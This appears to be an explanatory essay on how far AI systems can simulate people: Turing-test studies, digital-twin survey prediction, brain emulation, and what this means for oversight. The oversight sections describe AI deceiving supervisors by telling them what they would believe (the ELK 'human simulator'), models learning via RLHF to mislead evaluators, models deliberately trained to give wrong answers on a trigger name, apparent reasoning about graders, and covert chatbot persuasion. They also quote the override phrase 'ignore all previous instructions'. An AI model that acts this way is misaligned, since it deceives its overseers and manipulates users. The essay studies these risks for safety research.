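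The argument needs a different claim, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* calls this the bold physical Church–Turing thesis. If it is true, and people are finite physical systems, a universal Turing machine can simulate people. The argument doesn't require the brain to be a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that scientists can model rivers and rocks on a computer even though rivers and rocks aren't computers.

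Copeland and Shagrir regard the bold thesis as an open empirical hypothesis. The physicist Roger Penrose has conjectured that some mathematical insight is beyond any Turing machine. If physical processes in the brain produce such insight, the thesis is false, but Copeland and Shagrir call his conjecture highly controversial. The thesis may also fail if physical systems can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence, because no Turing machine can.

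Randomness seems less of a problem for simulating a person, whose life is finite. Turing discussed a similar case, a machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. If asked for the value of π, it might print 3.13 or 3.15. A digital computer could not predict which it would print, but it could choose between the likely values with suitable probabilities and give "the right sort of answer", so an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

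Even if the bold thesis is true, it does not link being smarter than humans to being able to simulate one. It implies only that some program would simulate the nurse, and an ordinary laptop could run that program if it had unlimited memory and time. If "able to simulate a human" meant only this, almost any computer would qualify, however unintelligent its software. The condition is only interesting if it means that the system could simulate a human in practice, which is much harder for several reasons.

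One obstacle is missing data. The nurse's interviews and messages record a small part of her life, and something she has never mentioned may decide what she does next. A more intelligent system could draw better conclusions from the record and ask her better questions, but it could not recover a fact that left no trace in its evidence.

Small causes can also have large effects. Turing wrote that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He noted that in the nervous system, too, a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse it sends out. A simulation of the nurse could therefore start out almost perfect and soon do something she doesn't. It might still behave in ways typical of her. That would satisfy her friends, but it wouldn't be enough for someone who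 needs to know whether she will resign on Tuesday.

The third obstacle, at least for brain emulation, is the amount of computation required. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2008 estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that running a human brain would take between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the emulation needs. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second could run the emulation 1,000 times faster than real time at the low end of that range, but would need about 32,000 years to run one second of it at the high end. A highly intelligent system might find a method that needs less computation, but the first half of the definition does not guarantee that one exists.

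### From simulation to superiority

The reverse inference, that a system able to simulate a human would be smarter than humans, is initially more plausible. A simulation that did everything a person would do in every situation would have all of that person's abilities, and someone could then run it faster. Turing estimated in 1950 that the machine parts corresponding to nerve cells already worked about 1,000 times faster than the cells. At that speed, a simulated accountant would do a year's work in about nine hours.

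But such an accountant would not be smarter than humans in every respect. She would prepare tax returns faster than anyone else, but she might still never find a proof that a great mathematician would see in an afternoon. Extra speed would not make her better at noticing that a friend is upset, either. She could use the extra time to study, though nobody knows how much that would improve her abilities.

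A system that could simulate *any* human would do better. Suppose a machine could simulate the accountant, the nurse and the mathematician from the earlier example, and always chose the best one for each task. It would score 90 on theorems, 90 on tax returns, 70 on translation, 75 on bargaining and 95 on noticing an upset friend. None of the three people could match all five scores, but on each task the machine would only equal the best of them. It would need extra speed, or a way to combine their skills, to surpass them.

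All of this applies only to simulations that reproduce abilities. A program that predicts the nurse's political views doesn't need to know any medicine. A character can also seem more capable than it is. A novelist can write a brilliant detective without being able to solve crimes, because the novelist decides who did it. Likewise, a language model playing a great physicist may talk convincingly about physics without producing any correct new results.

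### Searle, Block and the question of mind

Some philosophers object that even a perfect imitation of human behaviour would not show that a machine has a mind. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to write answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the man still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position.

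Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in a conversation of limited length. It would pass the Turing test just by looking up its answers. If the judge had only ten options at each of 30 turns, the machine would need more than 10<sup>30</sup> stored replies, so nobody could build it. But Block's argument needs only a conceivable case in which intelligent conversation comes from a process with no intelligence in it.

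Turing had already answered a related objection from Professor Jefferson, who held that a machine could equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem through the "polite convention that everyone thinks". This is a reasonable answer to Jefferson, but it works less well against Block, because anyone who knows that a machine is only looking up stored replies has good reason not to extend the convention to it.

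What a system does usually matters more than whether it has a mind, both for government oversight and for human supervision of AI systems. Shanahan and colleagues write that the difference between acting for oneself and merely role-playing it "starts to look a little moot" once the role-play affects the world, for example through email. If a model playing a fraudster persuades a pensioner to send money, the pensioner loses the money whether or not the model understood the conversation.

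Searle's and Block's objections would matter more to an authority deciding whether people could wrong a simulated person by deleting or mistreating it. Block's machine also shows why supervisors might want to know how a system produces its behaviour, because it would converse perfectly in any test up to its length limit but have no reply one turn later.

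## How well AI systems simulate people now

Language models can pass for a person in a 15-minute typed conversation, at least if someone tells them what kind of person to be. They are much worse at predicting how a particular person will answer a new question. Nobody has emulated a human brain.

### Passing for a human

The strongest evidence on behavioural imitation comes from the three-party version of Turing's test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator hold typed conversations with a person and a machine on a split screen. The person and the machine both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human, and after five minutes the interrogator had to choose which one was. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as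 the human witness, which left 1,023 games to analyse.

Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus the rules of the game and some recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that interrogators were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a second experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

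| System | Persona | Length of game | Interrogator took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
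| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

An interrogator who could not tell the difference would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in nearly three games out of four, significantly more often than chance. Careless guessing does not explain this result, because the same interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine.

Interrogators compare each conversation with their own idea of how people write, and a model can fit that idea better than a real stranger does. GPT-4.5's score above 50% therefore does not mean that it was more human than people are. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have matched the model if they had also been told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

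The results also support the earlier point that passing for a human is a separate skill from doing things well. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but without a persona it was no better at passing for a human. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A gap in a witness's knowledge, when interrogators noticed one, was one of the more reliable signs that the witness was human. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or gave orders such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few people tried this.

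GPT-4.5 could therefore simulate a human in this sense, though it was far from being smarter than humans in every respect. Even its successor, GPT-5, scored zero for storing long-term memories on the ten-domain scale.

When people write the persona prompt, they may deserve some of the credit for how human the model seems. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take" to do so. A more recent experiment suggests this has changed. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same game description that human players received and asked it to write its own persona prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

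The experiment took place in Finnish in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would identify the model, because models learn from much less Finnish text than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and unsure three times. Judges who relied on language did worst, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked somewhat better.

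Thirty-six games are too few to show that the judges were guessing. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is also compatible with judges who can pick the human about two-thirds of the time. The choice of judges probably matters too. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

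### Passing for one particular person

Imitating a specific individual is harder, because the judges may know that person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several simulations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the volunteer's real replies against the simulated ones. The strangers, who had seen only a basic profile, significantly preferred one simulation to the real person, but the friends most often ranked the real reply first.

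The language model in this experiment had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the friends' success is weak evidence about the best systems. The experiment is more useful for comparing methods. Training the model on the messages helped it copy the volunteer's style, letting it look up old messages helped it reproduce their opinions, and combining the two worked best. Messages more than about eight years old did not improve its scores on automated measures of similarity, possibly because the volunteer had changed since writing them.

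Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, asked whether a machine could imitate a person better than that person's friends could. They first ran the test without a machine. In ten groups of three people who knew each other, one person questioned two anonymous players, one of whom was pretending to be the other. The interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, a result that guessing could explain. Close friendship did not clearly help, perhaps because it improves the impostor as well as the judge. In the closest group, the interrogator was wrong every time, while in the next two closest groups the interrogator was always right.

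Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated the lead author, with access to an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations, his results on a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends and colleagues acted as interrogators. In 7 out of 10 rounds they chose Gemini over a friend imitating him, and in 13 out of 20 they chose the real man over Gemini.

Both results could easily be luck, and they concern a single person. The game was also easier for impostors than real life would be. The players had to discuss topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", so a machine could do well by writing like the man even if it knew little of what he knows.

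The rounds without a machine also show that beating people does not guarantee accuracy. Friends were so poor at spotting an impostor that a machine could do better and still often be wrong.

### Predicting a person's survey answers

Researchers can test how well AI systems predict individuals without any conversation. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), originally titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, is the largest such study based on interviews. The team has since repeated the analysis with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

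An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

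To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues gave the model that person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and told it to answer as the person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

When asked the survey questions again, the participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so Park and colleagues compare the simulations with this figure as well as with 100%. Dividing a simulation's accuracy by 79.5% gives its accuracy relative to the person's own consistency. The table adds a score for each method on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and 100% is the person's own consistency.

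| Method | Accuracy | Relative to own consistency | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

A claim that a simulation is "92% as accurate as the person" therefore sounds more impressive than it should. A program that knows nothing about anyone, and always gives the most popular answer, gets 75% by the same calculation. For the best simulation in the table, the share of the gap closed is:

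$$\frac{72.8-59.3}{79.5-59.3} = \frac{13.5}{20.2} \approx 0.67$$

On the 150 questions that counted, the best simulation would get about 109 right for a typical participant. Picking the most popular answer to each question would get 89 right, and the participant's own answers would match 119 times.

A simulation can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose the nurse gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten, at random. The chance that two of her answers match is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A program that always gave her usual answer would be right 90% of the time, so its relative accuracy would be 90/82, or about 110%. A score of 100% therefore does not mean that a simulation has captured everything about a person.

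Still, closing two-thirds of the gap is substantial, and the model did more than look up answers. The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model something to reason from for another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Cutting 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the model apparently got most of the benefit from a fairly small amount of information.

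The simulations did much worse on economic games, such as one in which the participant decides how much money to share with another person. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation was off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Two hours of interview and a long survey gave the model a lot of information about what people believe, but did not improve its predictions of what they would do with real money.

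Three members of the team, including Joon Sung Park, co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. The team designed the study and collected its data before the company existed. It has published its code and overall results, but not the interviews, so outsiders cannot fully check the most important part of the method.

### The Columbia twins

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University used surveys instead of interviews. Their dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. Anyone can use it to build "digital twins", which are language models given one person's answers and asked to respond to new questions as that person would. In the first tests, the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own earlier answers.

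In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in who answers higher or lower. If the answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that the twins' answers correctly showed which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

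The results for accuracy were similar. To measure it, Peng and colleagues divided the gap between each twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

| Information the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
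| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model a person's answers to 500 questions improved its accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no information about the person, and by no significant amount over giving it 14 facts such as their age, education and politics. The answers helped the model tell people apart, but only slightly.

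The twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they were copying on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This can hide individual errors, because a group's average can be right even when the answers for each person are wrong. If half of a group would answer 2 and the other half 6, twins that all answer 4 match the group's average without matching anyone in it.

The twins also tended to answer factual questions correctly even when the people they simulated did not know the answer. Turing had expected a machine playing his game to make deliberate mistakes so that its accuracy would not give it away. The twins also made well-known errors of judgment less often than people did, except when the researchers used a classic experiment that was probably described in the model's training data. A more capable model would not necessarily fix this. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but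 neither beat the older GPT-4.1 overall.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Some of the difference comes from how researchers calculate correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that the original interview study calculated its high correlation across questions for each participant. A simulation can do well on this measure by predicting that most people support one policy and oppose another, even if it cannot predict who disagrees. The Columbia figure compares people with each other on the same question, which is what matters for predicting how a particular nurse will vote.

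The questions also differed. Park and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes related to subjects participants had already discussed, and their best simulation had the participant's other answers to the same survey. The Columbia studies put people in new situations. The failure on economic games fits this explanation, because those simulations had plenty of information about participants' views but none about how they behaved in similar games.

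Newer models may explain part of the gap, at least for attitudes. Peng and colleagues found that their twins resembled a generic language model more than they resembled the people they copied. Park and colleagues found the opposite when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 an interview and a survey from each person. On the General Social Survey, their simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The interview and survey also restored some of the lost variety, raising the spread of simulated answers to 87% of the real spread, from 70% with only demographic information.

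But progress has not been uniform. Park and colleagues report that the older GPT-4o lost little variety when it had only demographic information, so the newer model was worse in this respect. Richer information did not make the simulations less rational in the economic games. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, on a set of behavioural tests called Psych-201, the training that turns a language model into an assistant made models from several families less like people, and that telling the assistant to adopt a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals. This agrees with what Kang and colleagues found for conversation.

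These studies compare the simulations with the person's own later answers, with simple statistics or with another model, but none compares them with the guesses of a spouse or close friend. The results therefore don't show whether current systems predict individuals better than humans do, which the first half of the two-part definition would require.

### Models trained on human behaviour

Park and colleagues trained a smaller model to behave like people, using other participants' interviews and answers to the target questions. It predicted survey answers with 75.2% accuracy, better than Claude Opus 5.5, but in the economic games it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

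The best-known model of this kind is Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. It learned to predict each choice from the instructions and what had happened so far in the experiment. For participants whose data it had not seen, it predicted choices better than models psychologists had designed for the purpose. It could also predict choices in experiments with a new story, a changed structure or an unfamiliar subject.

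These predictions of how people behave in experiments are impressive, but few of them are about a known individual's life. When Peng and colleagues based their digital twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that Centaur's older base model, the format of their questions or the unfamiliar tasks may explain this.

Critics object more strongly to the idea that Centaur explains how people think. Binz and colleagues present it as a candidate unified theory of cognition, partly because its internal workings became more like human data during training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) addresses the limits of prediction as explanation.

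Good predictions on ordinary experiments cannot show whether a model follows the task as a person does or has only learned a shortcut. In a hypothetical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and usually stays with one that has just paid out. A model could predict most of these choices by learning "repeat whatever just won", without using the instructions. A researcher could test for this by telling players to try to lose money instead. People would change their choices, but a model that had learned only the shortcut would keep predicting the old ones.

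### Predicting groups

Groups are easier to predict than individuals because many errors cancel out. A model that wrongly expects one nurse to support a strike and another to oppose it still gets the total right. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that is small enough to run on a laptop and needs no interviews or individual records. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5, 80.9% for Opus 5.5 and 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Predicting no difference counted as half right, so a model that always did this would score 50%.

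The errors were also fairly small. On the same surveys, the small model's predicted distribution of answers would match the real one if about 6% of respondents changed their answer. On new questions, the figure was 4.7% for the small model and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

Predicting how a group will react is harder. In the five psychology experiments that Park and colleagues used, their best simulations correctly predicted which experiments would have large effects and which small ones, but typically exaggerated the effects almost fivefold. A government that used such a simulation to test public health messages might choose the best one but badly overestimate how many people it would persuade. Five experiments are too few to say how often this would happen.

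### Brain emulation

Brain emulation has progressed mainly in very small animals. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the work into recording the activity of neurons, mapping how they connect, and building computer models from the results. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, but almost 40 years later nobody could use the map to simulate everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but does not fully show how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change.

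Collins (2018) judged in *The case for emulating insect brains* that simulating a human brain was not feasible because there was too little data and computing power. He proposed insects as an intermediate goal. He thought it might be possible within 20 years to realistically simulate whole insect nervous systems, with a rougher simulation of the body.

Researchers have since achieved part of this. In 2024 they completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues used the map to simulate the brain on a computer. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding.

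But the simulation treated each neuron as a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. It ignored the neuron's shape and most of the chemistry behind changes in a fly's state, such as hunger, and the connections between neurons did not change with experience. The simulation could help explain a reflex, but it did not reproduce the particular fly whose brain was mapped, including whatever that fly had learned.

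A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. If the number of neurons researchers could simulate doubled every year, they would need about 19 years to get from a fly's brain to a human's, even without adding the missing detail. Emulating a particular person would also require a map of that person's brain. Researchers made the fly's map by slicing a dead fly's brain into thousands of thin sections and photographing them with an electron microscope.

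Whether current AI can "simulate a human" depends almost entirely on what the phrase means. If it means passing for a person in a short conversation with strangers, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn as outdated, already did so. If it means emulating a brain, no system is close. Predicting how a particular person would answer has no natural pass mark, so anyone using it as a test would have to specify whose answers count, which questions to ask and how many mistakes to allow.

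## What the ability to simulate people changes for oversight

The ability to simulate people matters to oversight for two reasons. People who supervise an AI system often rely on its answers, and a system that can predict what they will believe may learn to tell them that instead of what it knows. A system that passes for a person, or wins someone's trust or affection, can also harm people who have no part in supervising it.

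### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the supervision problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and anti-theft machinery that is too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI system operates it. For each of many possible sequences of actions, a component of the system called the *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show. People judge some of these forecast videos, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose video people would probably like best.

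A video can look good even when the diamond is gone. The system's actions might leave a fake on the pedestal, or a camera that no longer shows the real room. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this because it might fail once the system's plans become sophisticated enough. They also think something has already gone wrong if people need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

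The predictor seems to have the missing information, because it could hardly forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft without representing the theft somehow. Knowledge that a system has but does not reveal in its ordinary output is called *latent knowledge*. To extract it, the owners add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

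Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

| Case | Viewer's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops a thief at the door | Safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
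| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Safe | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The training data contain only cases like the top two, because people could not label the last one correctly. Both reporters answer every training case the same way, so they get the same score, and the data give no reason to prefer the honest one.

If the people labelling the videos make mistakes, the wrong reporter fits the data better. Suppose they label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong in a predictable way. The direct translator matches 990 labels, while a good human simulator matches all 1,000.

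### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can think of any plausible case in which it would fail, even an unlikely one. They chose this standard because they worry that a remedy that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

One approach is to collect data on which the two reporters would disagree. A person could try to fool other people while operating the vault, then label the video truthfully. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter could simulate a viewer who checks for everything a human could think of. It would match all the labels and still fail to report a theft that depended on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but a system might gain knowledge in training faster than any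 assistant could explain it to people.

Another approach is to penalise features that a human simulator would probably have. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, which might make it more complicated or slower than a translator, so developers could favour simple, fast reporters. But a model of human reasoning has a roughly fixed size, while translation can become arbitrarily hard. If the predictor represents the room as a list of atoms, even finding the diamond takes a lot of work, and simulating the viewer may be easier. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising slowness than complexity, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

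The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then invited others to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and awards totalling $274,000. One prize-winning idea uses a series of thefts, each slightly quicker than the last, until one is too quick for the camera to catch. A direct translator would report every theft, but a human simulator would switch abruptly from "gone" to "safe" even though the theft had barely changed. Developers could therefore penalise abrupt switches. But an honest reporter would also switch abruptly if the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, because adding "not" barely alters the wording of a sentence but greatly changes its meaning.

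These counterexamples show that the remedies are not guaranteed to work, but they are much weaker evidence that the remedies would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that even the simple method of training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter.

### What researchers have found since

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the distinction into mathematics. In simplified form, the two kinds of answer are:

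$$a_{\text{honest}} = \arg\max_y \; P_{\text{system}}(y \mid o_{\text{system}})$$

$$a_{\text{simulated}} = \arg\max_y \; P_{\text{reviewer}}(y \mid o_{\text{reviewer}})$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $o$ is what the system or the reviewer observes, and $\arg\max$ picks the answer with the highest probability. If the system's evidence makes it 95% likely that the diamond is gone, but the video makes a reviewer 98% sure it is safe, the honest answer is "gone", while simulating the reviewer gives "safe".

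Friedl and colleagues prove two results about training that rewards answers the reviewer believes. If the reviewer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the best possible reward under all conditions gives the simulated answer. If the reviewer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the simulated answer, provided the training process doesn't favor any of the equally successful systems over the others.

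The paper's title suggests more than this. The second result does not show that a simulator is likely, and it does not apply to methods that look inside the system to choose between equally successful candidates. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only a model's text cannot tell an honest system from one that makes up plausible answers. It recommends using signals that the model cannot control independently.

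There is also some experimental evidence that rewarding approval teaches a model about its reviewers' weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models that learned from an imperfect reward became better at persuading human evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The misleading models may just have learned what a convincing answer looks like, without knowing the right answers.

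Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested models that did have the right answers. The researchers trained the models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In addition problems, for example, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt named Bob. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested it on hard questions with Bob.

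The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true from false. Probes that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and probes that had learned the truth from Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method closed 75% of this gap, which puts it at roughly 0.79. So the models usually represented the truth even when they gave a wrong answer. But the largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and the researchers had added the mistakes to models that were already trained. A system that had learned from human judgements throughout its training might represent the truth less clearly.

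Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. The main stage of training rewards accurate reconstruction, which avoids one source of the human simulator problem because nobody has to judge whether a description sounds right.

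Anthropic has used the method to check its own models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that it revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one. Bazzani and Mossing also asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify facts such as an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own internal activity than when it read the essay.

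The descriptions still contain many false claims, and Bazzani and Mossing found that long training made them less useful for some checks. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the output of such tools often reflects their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. A supervisor could then get a fluent and even correct account that reveals nothing about what the monitored model knows.

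*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator supplied training data, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly.

### What a human simulator needs

To mislead its supervisors in this way, a system needs a good model of how they judge the answers they review, and it needs to know something relevant that they don't. It does not have to be smarter than humans in every respect. The vault's AI could do this even if it were very bad at translation, bargaining and noticing that a friend is upset.

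Even a narrow system can have information its supervisors don't. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its laser measurements to both its AI and a human. The human sees all the data but cannot interpret them, so the AI may get much more information from them about the shape and distance of nearby objects.

Reviewers may also be easier to predict than the survey participants whose "digital twins" were inaccurate in unfamiliar situations. A reporter learns from thousands of its reviewers' verdicts on the kind of question it will face again. The poor accuracy of general-purpose simulations therefore gives little reassurance that a reporter can't predict its reviewers.

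### Persuasion in ordinary use

Most people who talk to chatbots are not supervising them, and the worry for these people is that a chatbot might change their minds, pretend to be someone else or make them emotionally dependent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under fairly realistic conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

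For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
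|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so. But even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a whole conversation. The group also rated its chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and was less willing to keep using it.

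A determined company could probably do somewhat better, because Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. But they also chose a topic on which most Americans do not have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election.

The large effect, 0.36, was measured immediately after the conversation, and some of it would fade. In an earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the same were true here, the effect would fall to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect. Conversations can also change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), they made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition.

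A machine can do all of this without passing for a human. People in the open conversation readily recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their views. Telling them that they were talking to an AI would probably have made little difference.

### Rules on imitation

Such a notice is more useful against mistaken identity, and the European Union now requires one. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, providers must design their systems so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that most of Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. One exception is the labelling of AI-generated content, which existing systems have until 2 December 2026 to implement, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. Some businesses wrongly assumed they had more time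 for everything because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

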